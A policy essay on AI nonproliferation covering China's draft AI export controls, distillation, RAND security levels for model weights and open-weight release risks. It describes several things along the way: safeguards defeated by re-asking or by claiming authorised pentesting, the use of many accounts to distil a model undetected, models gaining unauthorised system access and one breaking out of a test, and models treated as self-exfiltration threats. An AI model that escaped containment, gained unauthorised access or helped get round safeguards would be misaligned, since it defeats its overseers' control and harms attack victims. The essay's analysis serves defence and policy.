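China, by contrast, has published its proposed rules. They would amend a catalogue dating from 2001 that lists prohibited technology, which companies may not export, and restricted technology, which they need a licence to export. Companies can export technology outside the catalogue without a licence but have to register the contract, as Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* explains.

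Announcement 48, the draft of 16 October 2026, would add six AI technologies to the prohibited class and 17 to the restricted class. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes them in some detail:

- Besides malicious-code tools and models trained on core data, the prohibited class would include high-performance AI agents for defence, critical infrastructure or core government systems, and some systems for checking whether images and recordings are authentic.
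- Besides the core technology of leading models and tools for finding software flaws, the restricted class would include some chip designs and methods for linking more than 10,000 AI chips. Voice recognition and the translation of China's minority languages are on the list too.

According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, the core technology of a model includes its weights, important checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods for training the model or making it run faster. A company could therefore need a licence to explain how it trained a model, even if it kept the weights in its own country.

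The controls on a restricted model would depend on how it goes abroad. Handing the weights to a foreign customer would require a licence, even if the Chinese developer kept the intellectual property. Loading them onto the developer's own cloud abroad would also be an export, but the licence could be automatic. The controls would not cover access through an API, app or website, or "lightweight" versions that run on a phone or laptop. Exempting lightweight versions is risky for nonproliferation because their weights are stored on the user's device, and the ministry has not said how small a model must be to qualify.

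In its answers, the ministry exempts foreigners' API access to restricted models but does not say that the exemption covers prohibited ones.

For an ordinary licence, China's technology trade regulations give officials up to 30 working days to approve an application in principle. Only then can the company hold substantive negotiations with the buyer, and officials have another 15 working days to approve the signed contract. An automatic licence would allow the export almost as soon as the company files, according to Xinhua.

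Automatic licences could cover open-source releases, Chinese-run data centres abroad, chip manufacturing abroad, joint research that uses foreign resources, and work on international standards. Oddly, a developer might then wait two months for permission to give its weights to one foreign hospital but be able to publish the same weights to everyone almost at once.

One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, including exports already under way. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) says companies must register when they sell the technology, license it for use abroad, or transfer ownership or control of it to a foreign entity. The ministry can add other triggers. On the form, companies report the recipient, the end use and any export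 made without a contract. ChinaTalk thinks this last item may refer to open-source releases and code shared within a company.

Registration does not seem to have delayed companies much. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to an account run by China's state broadcaster and cited in ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*.

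The ownership trigger follows a dispute over Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents. Manus had moved to Singapore, and in December 2025 Meta agreed to buy it. Chinese regulators then reviewed the deal and had it reversed. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) evidently describes the same case, without naming the companies. The regulators looked at where the technology came from and how it had moved abroad, and gave little weight to the company's new location. ChinaTalk expects that similar deals would need an export licence under the new rules.

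### After the consultation closed

The ministries do not appear to have published a final catalogue since comments closed on 15 November. On 17 November, Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) defended the draft as a routine revision aimed at no particular country. Two law firm notes later still described the changes as proposals: Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), dated 1 December, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December. The proposed bans and licences are therefore not in force, and the registration requirement still applies.

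In late November, the commerce ministry and seven other departments published a plan for trade in services that encourages companies to sell AI services abroad as long as they prevent technology from leaking out (etnet, *服務貿易發展「十五五」規劃發布*, 2026). This fits the exemption for API access. Some developers have already become more cautious. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, by Ding and Anderson, reports that Alibaba released its latest flagship model without the weights.

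### The two regimes compared

The table leaves out sanctions and bans on weapons-related uses, which apply separately.

| Route abroad | US rules without a special order | Anthropic order of 12 June | China's draft, for restricted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights sent to a foreign customer | No general licence requirement | Licence | Licence |
| Developer's own servers abroad | No general licence requirement | Licence | Licence, possibly automatic |
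| API or app | Traditionally not an export | Licence | Not covered |
| Foreign employee at home | Licence if the technology is controlled | Licence | No specific rule |
| Sale of the company | Investment review | No separate rule | Licence, as well as investment review |

China's draft has no specific rule on foreign employees because it applies when technology moves out of the country. China's Export Control Law does cover supplying controlled items to foreigners within China, but the AI entries belong to separate rules on technology trade.

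The biggest difference is over API access. The draft would protect Chinese technology from foreign competitors, who learn fairly little from API access. The American order was meant to prevent attacks, and an attacker may need only API access. If both approaches were in force, a criminal whom an American company turned away could sign up for a restricted Chinese model without anyone needing a licence.

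The United States and China have each also planned easier terms for their partners. The US Diffusion Rule favoured 18 allies, and China's commerce ministry told journalists it would give extra help with technology exports between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization.

### Making the two regimes compatible

The two governments would first need common definitions. They could agree to count any transfer of model weights as an export, whether the weights are on a server or a phone. They could also distinguish use with safeguards from use without them, because the same model can carry very different risks depending on its safeguards, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did. A joint rule might require a licence for weights and for unsafeguarded use, but only an identity check for ordinary use of a powerful model.

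Mutual recognition of licences would be harder. Suppose a hospital group in Brazil wants to host one American and one Chinese model. If Washington has already checked the group's security, Beijing could accept that check and save everyone time. But each government would inherit the other's mistakes, and American officials have approved chip sales to a company whose registered address turned out to be an empty office. It would be safer to begin by sharing refusals, because a wrong refusal loses a company a sale, while a wrong approval may release weights that can never be recovered.

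The two governments could also recognise each other's safety tests. MacCarthy proposes that a neutral body set safety standards covering cyber attacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, and that authorised auditors certify that models meet them. Cloud providers and download sites in the United States would have to check that foreign open-weight models were certified before hosting them. China could build a similar system or rely on the American one. This would keep dangerous models off the main American sites, but servers in countries without such a rule could still host them.

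A shared list of denied users would have to be short, because Washington will not give up its blacklists of Chinese companies and Beijing will not enforce them. Both governments might agree to exclude groups on the UN's terrorism lists and people whose accounts a developer has closed for serious hacking. To compare lists without exposing other customers, companies would need a method such as private set intersection, which reveals only the entries that appear on both lists. Converting each passport number into a code with a simple hash would offer little protection, because a nine-digit number has only a billion possible values and a good gaming chip can try them all in about a second.

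These controls work only if developers know who their customers are. For ordinary use, a verified payment method and phone number might be enough. A customer who wants a model without safeguards should have to provide company records and disclose the company's real owner and the intended use. Resellers would have to make the same checks, because otherwise the developer would know only the reseller's identity. American companies officially bar users in China, but MacCarthy reports that many Chinese researchers use American models through proxies abroad, and that Chinese authorities have implicitly tolerated this.

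### Distillation

Even when a model's weights are secure, another developer can distil the model by training its own on the model's answers. A licence requirement for weights does not apply because that developer never receives the original weights, and China's draft would exempt the API access that makes this copying possible.

Suppose that 1,000 accounts each ask 1,000 questions over 30 days, and that the answers average 1,000 tokens. Each account would stand out little, since it asks about 33 questions a day, which is normal for a busy programmer. Together, the accounts would collect a billion tokens, which would cost $25,000 at $25 per million. A billion tokens is far too little text to train a large model from scratch, but it may be enough to teach an existing open-weight model a particular skill.

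American companies have accused Chinese developers of taking their models' abilities, and US officials repeated such claims in 2026. MacCarthy writes that officials accepted the industry's reports of theft and that the State Department told embassies to warn other countries about Chinese models. Beijing has responded with a charge of "AI hegemonism", and Chinese authorities told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, saying that security flaws allowed American surveillance. These statements from the two governments do not establish whether any particular company copied a model.

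It is difficult to prove that a developer deliberately trained its model on the outputs of another company's model. Similar answers from the two models are weak evidence, because the internet contains a lot of AI-written text that a developer can include in its training data by accident. Account records are better evidence, but they belong to the company making the accusation and contain its customers' data. A joint agreement could let a neutral examiner inspect the records and report only whether the accounts belonged to the accused developer.

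The United States and China would also have to separate the commercial complaint about copying models from the security one. Beijing has little reason to protect Anthropic's or OpenAI's profits, but it has more reason to act if someone copies the hacking capabilities of a closed model, American or Chinese, into an open-weight model that criminals can download.

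## Setting common security requirements for model weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights gets past every control described so far, because the thief needs no export licence, no chips for training and no account that the developer could close. The owner may not notice the theft. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

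Theft also makes each developer's security everyone's concern. If four developers guard similar models well and a fifth doesn't, thieves will target the fifth. A joint agreement therefore needs a minimum security standard for every developer of a covered model, in every member country.

### What a standard has to cover

Most researchers never need to copy the weights. They can run or adjust the model through software that does not let them extract the weights, and a colleague can approve any exception. Some experts RAND consulted thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible.

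Developers also have to know where every copy of the weights is, including backups and checkpoints. In the May 2025 talk *Security*, a leader of the Security Level 5 Task Force, an industry group that drafts security standards, said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops.

A limit on outgoing data can slow a thief who gets past every other defense. The table shows how long it would take to copy out the weights of the two models from the earlier worked example, which have 2.8 trillion and 30 billion parameters, assuming one byte per parameter.

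| Limit on outgoing data | Large model (2.8 terabytes) | Distilled model (30 gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 gigabytes a second (a fast ordinary connection) | 37 minutes | 24 seconds |
| 10 megabytes a second | 3 days | 50 minutes |
| 1 megabyte a second | 32 days | 8 hours |

A token of text takes up about four bytes, so a limit of one megabyte a second allows 250,000 tokens a second, enough to send 5,000 people 50 tokens a second each. A popular service needs far more and would have to raise the limit or spread its customers over many sites. This may be why RAND's experts disagreed about such limits, with some calling them extremely useful and others calling them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. The limits protect small models poorly, and they help protect large ones only if somebody monitors the traffic.

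Confidential computing protects weights while a model is running by keeping them encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip, where even the machine's operator can't read them. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was the right next step, although it was not ready for everyday use in 2024. In September 2026 the company OPAQUE released an open standard under which a server receives the key to a model's weights only after proving that its hardware and software meet the developer's conditions.

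Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes two weaknesses in the standard. The public test suite uses artificial evidence and confirms only that the code's logic works, so a developer still has to test the actual machines. The system also cannot distinguish an authorised key from one that an attacker has extracted from the hardware.

A standard should also specify how thoroughly developers must vet staff and suppliers, how often an independent team must try to break in, and how soon developers must report a theft. Other countries need prompt reports so that they have time to patch software or tighten the screening of DNA orders before the thief uses the model.

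Securing model weights does little to protect know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* proposes a separate set of security levels for research ideas, some of which an employee can pass on in a brief conversation.

### RAND's five levels

Most discussion of weight security now uses the scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted attackers into five classes by their money, skills, staff and existing access. Each security level (SL) is the protection needed to stop the corresponding class and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

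| Level | Attackers it should stop | Their budget for one operation | Main measures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 | Access controls and logs, multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, managed encryption keys, guarded data centres, outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, corporate spies and insiders | Up to $1 million | A few central copies, restricted software interfaces, approval by several people, two independent layers of defence |
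| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Up to $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, vetting of investors, four layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence, eight layers |

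The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some believed the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, and others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation, so the lists of measures for SL4 and SL5 are informed guesses. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

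RAND offered the lists as guidelines and said they were not a compliance regime, but an agreement between governments needs requirements that an auditor can check one by one. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) comes much closer to providing them. It turns SL3 into 262 controls, adapted from a public catalogue by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and estimates that a developer could phase them in within six to 12 months.

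The task force has started work on the highest security level. The first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) would put the weights in enclaves inside a network with no outside connections. Each enclave would occupy a single building and run only tested and signed code. Staff would fall into five tiers of vetting, and nobody could enter the most sensitive areas alone. The draft also classes a model that tries to copy itself out as an insider threat, but leaves specific defences to later versions.

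Some of these requirements depend on technology that developers can't yet buy. Thiergart and colleagues note that the memory protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips relies on a separate processor, and that commercial chips are not designed to withstand physical attacks. They also doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough without government help.

### Where developers stand

On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. It cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, as saying they were "not even fully" at SL3. *Closing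 the AI Security Gap*, a commentary from the same year, puts the leading companies broadly at SL3. No developer appears to have published an independent audit that would confirm its level.

Anthropic's account is consistent with these estimates. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, the company's report says its protections are meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or the most advanced state attackers. Anthropic believes no leading developer has reached that higher standard. The report lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data and a requirement that two people approve access to weights. It also includes caveats about six of the controls, but the public version redacts the caveats and doesn't identify which six.

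A developer could meet a security standard that covers only model weights and still have its model used without authorisation. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic obtained an API key that gave access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and found that nobody had reached the weights.

Developers choose their own security targets. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommended about SL2 for models that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction, and about SL4 for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic introduced protections against criminal groups in May 2025 because it could not rule out that its model could help someone make such weapons. Google DeepMind's framework acknowledged that some safeguards lose much of their value to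 society unless other developers adopt them too.

### What governments require

The EU has the most detailed official rules. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet the AI Act's duty to secure models with systemic risk. An earlier draft named SL3 as the minimum. Under the final code, signatories instead choose which attackers to defend against, including at least insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. They should keep a register of where the weights are, encrypt them, vet staff and commission independent security reviews. Signatories have five days to report a theft of the weights.

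The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice exempts a model from its security measures if a more capable one is already available for download. This is sensible, because protecting a model's weights achieves little when anyone can get a better model. The first list of signatories, which the European Commission published in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but no Chinese developers.

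California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, but it does not set a minimum level of security. Developers must report a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, which is far too late for a joint warning system. NIST is drafting versions of its security controls for AI systems, but no federal law requires developers to meet a particular security level.

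China grades computer systems under its Multi-Level Protection Scheme, which has five levels, as RAND's framework does. The Chinese levels depend on how much damage a breach would do to citizens, public order or national security, while RAND's depend on who is attacking, so a Chinese "level 3" certificate and an American claim of SL3 would mean different things. China does not appear to have a public standard specifically for model weights. Its leading developers have published most of their weights anyway, although Alibaba's decision to withhold its latest flagship model suggests that theft will become a bigger concern there.

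### Which level to require

Hendrycks and colleagues aim to stop terrorists and insiders, but not the most capable states. That goal corresponds to SL3 or SL4. They rely on the threat of sabotage to deter states, and SL5 would also make sabotage harder.

The opposing view is that weights stolen by a state can spread further. Foresight Institute's *Lisa Thiergart*, a profile of the task force's senior director, describes protection against states as critical to keeping unsafe models from both hostile governments and non-state actors. A government would rarely give such a model to terrorists on purpose, because they might use it against that government, but it could lose control of its copy. In 2016 and 2017 unknown people published hacking tools taken from the US National Security Agency. One helped spread WannaCry, an attack that locked 200,000 computers in 150 countries and that Washington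 blamed on North Korea. The NSA is one of the world's best-protected agencies, so a less careful one might also fail to keep stolen weights secret.

The choice between these views depends largely on how often a state would let a stolen model reach terrorists. Suppose, using invented figures, that terrorists have a 2% chance each year of stealing a model protected at SL3, and a foreign state has a 30% chance. If the state's copy then has a 1% chance of reaching terrorists, the state's theft adds 0.3 percentage points to the yearly risk that terrorists get the model. If that chance is 20%, the theft adds six points, three times the direct risk. The two routes are equally dangerous when about one in 15 copies stolen by states reaches terrorists.

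A second argument for a higher level is that attackers are improving. Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND scale, warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. If he is right, a criminal group could soon mount an operation that only a state could manage in 2024. A fixed list of SL3 measures would then go out of date for much the same reason as a fixed compute threshold. The parties should define the requirement by the attacker it must stop, and revise the list of measures every year.

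In my view of the evidence, SL3 is the right minimum to require now because developers can reach it within a year.

 A model that could help a novice make a pathogen may justify SL4, since a single leak could not be undone.

### The cost in money and research speed

Public estimates of the burden mostly cover how long the work would take. The estimate for SL3 is six to 12 months, and the task force wants to give companies the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Planning has to start years earlier, because developers can't add secure buildings and chips at short notice.

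Delays from security checks could cost more than locks and guards. At the chip prices used earlier, a cluster that can complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 100 days costs about $1 billion. If the checks leave it idle 5% of the time, the developer loses the use of $50 million worth of chips.

SL5 would also change how developers train models. Thiergart and colleagues concede that training across several sites may become infeasible, because large amounts of data would have to move between enclaves on encrypted physical media. They speculate that sites could exchange updates this way once a day, though current training methods usually exchange them far more often.

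Security work has already interrupted research. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Those measures were meant to contain the models, not to prevent theft, but they give some idea of the disruption that security requirements for weights could cause.

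A developer might still gain from adopting SL5. Suppose SL5 slows research by 10%, so the developer loses 1.2 months of progress over a year. Suppose also that the developer has a six-month lead, which a rival state would wipe out by stealing the weights. Cutting the annual chance of such a theft from 30% to 5% would save an average of 1.5 months, slightly more than the 1.2 months lost. If the slowdown is 20%, the developer loses 2.4 months and will probably refuse unless a government requires the measures or helps to pay for them.

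### Securing a rival that you also spy on

The United States and China each have reason to want the other's models protected from terrorists, but each may also want to steal those models. Security advice that helps a rival keep out criminals could also keep out the advising government's spies, and a government that describes its own defences shows the other where to look for gaps.

A minimum of SL3 eases this conflict because SL3 is not designed to stop a determined intelligence agency, so each government could help the other reach it without giving up much chance of spying. Helping a rival reach SL5 would give up far more of that chance, so a joint standard will probably stop at SL3 or SL4 even if each country wants SL5 for itself. Terrorists could then still obtain weights from a careless state.

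Publishing a common standard is the easiest step. RAND's 262 controls are meant for general use, and both countries already work with the information security standard ISO 27001, which China has adopted as a national standard. Officials could agree on a list of controls without revealing how any company applies them. But a company can meet the requirements on paper and still be easy to steal from, so the other country would learn little about its actual security.

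Audits by a trusted third party would provide better evidence. RAND has drawn lessons for AI security from compliance regimes in the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors, but national authorities can enforce those rules, and no authority has that power over both the United States and China. An auditor who examined both countries' developers would also learn the weak points of both, and so become an attractive target for spies. Auditors could reduce this risk by working only on the developer's premises, taking no documents away and reporting only a pass or fail. How much access foreign inspectors could have is part of the wider problem of verification.

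With reciprocal certificates, each government would certify its own developers and accept the other's certificates. Neither would have to admit foreign inspectors, but each would have to trust the other's inspectors. The Common Criteria arrangement, under which about 30 countries, not including China, recognise each other's security certificates for IT products, suggests how limited such trust can be. Since 2014 its members have generally had to recognise only certificates based on the less demanding tests, even though many of them are allies.

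The two governments could also exchange information about threats. They could use their new incident channel to report the theft of a covered model's weights by a criminal group or an unknown thief. A government would hesitate to report a theft if it suspected the other government, and it might keep quiet about a software flaw that its own intelligence agency was using. Warnings about criminal groups would be easier to share, especially if they described who was at risk and left out how the sender knew.

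A published standard and a duty to report thefts are the most realistic combination for now. Certificates could follow once the two sides have compared a few results. Hardware checks would be harder to agree on. OPAQUE tested its system on chips from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, all American companies, and Beijing may not trust American hardware to control when a Chinese model can run.

### Help with nuclear security as a precedent

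Rivals have helped each other with security before. According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), the United States shared the technology for permissive action links with the Soviet Union to reduce the risk of an accidental or rogue launch. These coded locks prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States did not share the technology with China or Pakistan. American experts had a history of contact with their Soviet counterparts, and the lack of such contact with China and Pakistan hampered cooperation. American officials also feared that better locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness.

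Similarly, an AI developer confident that nobody can steal its weights may build more dangerous models or use them more widely. RAND adds that many AI safety techniques can also improve a model's capabilities, and suggests that cooperation on risk management and incident reporting is safer than sharing technology. The United States might also learn from China, since all three Chinese AI regulations in force when RAND wrote required some form of incident reporting.

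The nuclear comparison fits weight security badly. Coded locks on nuclear weapons did not stop American satellites from counting Soviet missiles, but good weight security would hide much of what a rival wants to know. Armed forces controlled the nuclear weapons, while private companies hold most of the weights and would have to let the experts in. The most useful hardware protections are also built into advanced AI chips, whose export to China the United States restricts.

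A training centre may be a better model than a shared lock. In 2016 the United States and China opened a nuclear security centre in Beijing, where staff could practise protecting nuclear material without showing foreigners a working weapons site. Staff at a similar centre for AI could practise protecting an open-weight model, since nobody would gain anything by stealing it. Specialists from both countries could set up the SL3 controls around it and hire commercial testers to try to break in. Neither government would have to reveal its hackers' methods or the layout of a real data centre.

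## Risks and benefits of open-weight release

Security requirements protect weights that developers want to keep private, but many developers publish theirs. Mozilla found that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, were Chinese-built and open-weight in August 2026, according to Hall in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*. Limiting such releases is the most disputed part of nonproliferation because published weights are available both to legitimate users, such as hospitals, and to criminals, such as extortion gangs.

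### The case for limits

Nobody can undo an open-weight release. The developer permanently loses the ability to detect and disrupt misuse, improve the safeguards after an attack, choose who gets access or withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government.

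Users can also remove the safeguards through fine-tuning, a short extra round of training. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2025 AISI finding that a few dozen examples and a few minutes are enough. AISI had little need for fine-tuning in the July tests, because DeepSeek V4-Pro refused tasks only sometimes, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a finished program operates), and the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

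Finally, nobody monitors use, because requests to a private copy never pass through the developer's servers or filters.

The case for caution rests on three facts together: safeguards on open-weight models are weak, the developer cannot monitor for misuse, and it cannot recall the model. Weak safeguards would matter less if monitoring or recall were possible. A developer that waits too long can still publish later, but it cannot undo a release if the model proves more capable than expected.

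### The case for openness

Some safety research, including work by AISI's Model Transparency team, requires the model weights. Closed developers choose which outsiders get special access. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that this access is much harder to get for academics who study attacks than for those who study defence.

Model refusals can also hinder defenders. In summer 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a test and got into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Hugging Face wanted to investigate using commercial American models, but these refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

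An open model also keeps working if its developer or a government later decides to withdraw it. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 overnight in June 2026, but nobody can switch off a downloaded copy that way. A hospital can run its copy on its own machines and keep patient records there.

This independence matters most in countries that cannot train their own models. Gomes cites a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta and colleagues, who found that only 39 countries host public cloud regions (clusters of data centres that rent out computing), and that 30 of them offer the type of chip that AI needs. The United States and China together have 49 regions with such chips, and the rest of the world has 52. A country without the chips to train a large model can still download a small one and adapt it to its own language and laws.

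Open models are also often cheaper. AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, a test using 100 million tokens cost about $85 on Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 on GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Open weights are harder to inspect than open-source software, although supporters of open release compare the two. Outsiders can read open-source code and report flaws, but nobody can read billions of numbers that way, a point Anthropic's Dario Amodei made in a 2025 interview. Outsiders can test an open model as thoroughly as they like and publish what they find, but they cannot repair copies other people have already downloaded.

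### How far open models trail closed ones

The lag between closed and open models is a rough measure of Toner's adaptation buffer, the time defenders have to prepare. AISI measured it by finding a closed model that did about as well as the open one and counting the months between their releases. Its testers used 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from some a data analyst could solve to others that usually require more than ten years' experience. Models got five attempts at each task.

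A harder exercise put each model inside a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. No defenders try to stop the intruder, so the result probably overstates how well each model would do against a defended network.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compares models in several fields, including hacking, and estimated in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that open models generally lag the frontier by about four months.

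| Tester and measure | Open model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, internal tests | Open models of January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| CAISI, several fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |

These estimates differ partly because they cover different models and abilities. Together they support a lag of several months, and AISI's series suggests that the lag has shrunk. But even a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability when the best closed models have just improved sharply.

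Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested the model together for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), using ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

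The difference was greatest at the most dangerous stage, where an attacker can make the browser run any code. Kimi K3 never reached this stage, while the best comparison models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. But the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not block any of the work. An ordinary criminal, who would face the American safeguards, might therefore get more help from Kimi K3, even though it is the weaker model.

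Kimi K3 completed one simulated attack on a company network, which was unexpected given the performance of earlier open models. In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular, a security testing company, found that the model was much more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long attacks but had no verified success on Irregular's hardest problems.

AISI says the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. If open models had stayed four to seven months behind closed ones, an open equivalent would have appeared between August and November. AISI warned against assuming this, and Kimi K3 was well short of that level in July.

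### What attackers have done

In the best-known case, which came to light at the end of October, the security company CrowdStrike found that Vapor Panda, a hacking group it links to the Chinese state, had targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, telecoms companies and 19 organisations in the United States. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) identified a DeepSeek model and a second commercial model in the attacks.

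The group ran the models through ARTEX, a free program that gives a model hacking tools and divides an intrusion into tasks. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said human hackers typically enter up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500 (Kapko, 2026, *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*).

CrowdStrike told Kapko that about 70% of the targets, or roughly 140, were confirmed victims or showed evidence that gave it moderate confidence of a break-in, so this figure is an estimate. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that CrowdStrike confirmed further activity after a break-in at nine organisations. A person stayed in charge throughout and gave instructions in Mandarin.

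Cheap models make this kind of campaign much easier to afford. One intrusion used about 1.4 billion input tokens. At the rates in AISI's tests, this would cost about $17 on DeepSeek V4-Pro and $1,190 on Opus 4.6. If all 200 attacks were as large, the total would be about $3,300 on DeepSeek and $238,000 on Opus. A government can afford either, but a small gang may be able to afford only DeepSeek. These figures are rough because prices depend on the mix of input and output, and Vapor Panda may have used another DeepSeek version.

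The campaign is still weak evidence for limits on publishing model weights. A group working for the Chinese state could probably get a Chinese model whether or not its developer published the weights. It is also unclear from the news reports whether Vapor Panda ran its own copy or used a hosted service. ARTEX can also connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Google's investigators have also seen extortion gangs use ARTEX since late August. Its author withdrew the code in October because of the misuse, but copies still circulate. This is a small-scale example of why withdrawing a published model would not work.

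Criminals have used closed models too. CrowdStrike studied four other hacking groups, active between May and August, that had left their AI systems exposed on the internet. The groups mostly used versions of Anthropic's Claude, along with DeepSeek's open models, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026). They often got around the safeguards by claiming the work was authorised security testing.

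One group broke into at least 15 health organisations in Argentina. Another accessed Claude through a Chinese proxy service. An Indonesian attacker with limited skills compromised several Indonesian government sites, although he sometimes had to prompt the model to continue, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ поставил кибератаки на конвейер*.

This sample may understate the misuse of open models, because a careful criminal running a private copy leaves far less evidence. CrowdStrike could study these groups because they were careless, and developers of closed models keep records that can help investigators.

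Deccan Chronicle's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) carried a Bloomberg report that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI. The increase fits the other evidence, but a before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of it AI caused or how much depended on open weights.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds to what people could already do with search engines, existing software, closed models and older open models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out a way to assess it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An assessor identifies a specific threat, establishes how serious it already is and how well existing defences work, then looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse. Finally, the assessor considers how easily defenders could respond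 and states the assumptions made.

Suppose 100 criminals want to carry out a certain attack. Fifty could do it with existing tools, and another 20 could do it by tricking a closed model into helping. If a new open model would enable 90 of them, its marginal contribution is 20 attackers, because 70 could already do it. If another developer then publishes an equally good model, the second release adds almost nothing.

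OpenAI made a comparison of this kind before it released gpt-oss, its open-weight model, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues describe training the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. It still did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model, though it did slightly better than existing open models in biology. The test was sensible, but OpenAI was evaluating its own product.

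The attacks by the four groups suggest that the newest open models add fairly little risk, at least for ordinary crime. NDTV's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Guardrails To Boost Cyberattacks, Says CrowdStrike* reports that the attackers almost always used older versions and relied on common weaknesses that their victims could have fixed. AI gave them speed and scale. Meyers thought cost was one reason they chose older models, so a release that lowers prices can add risk even if it adds no new ability.

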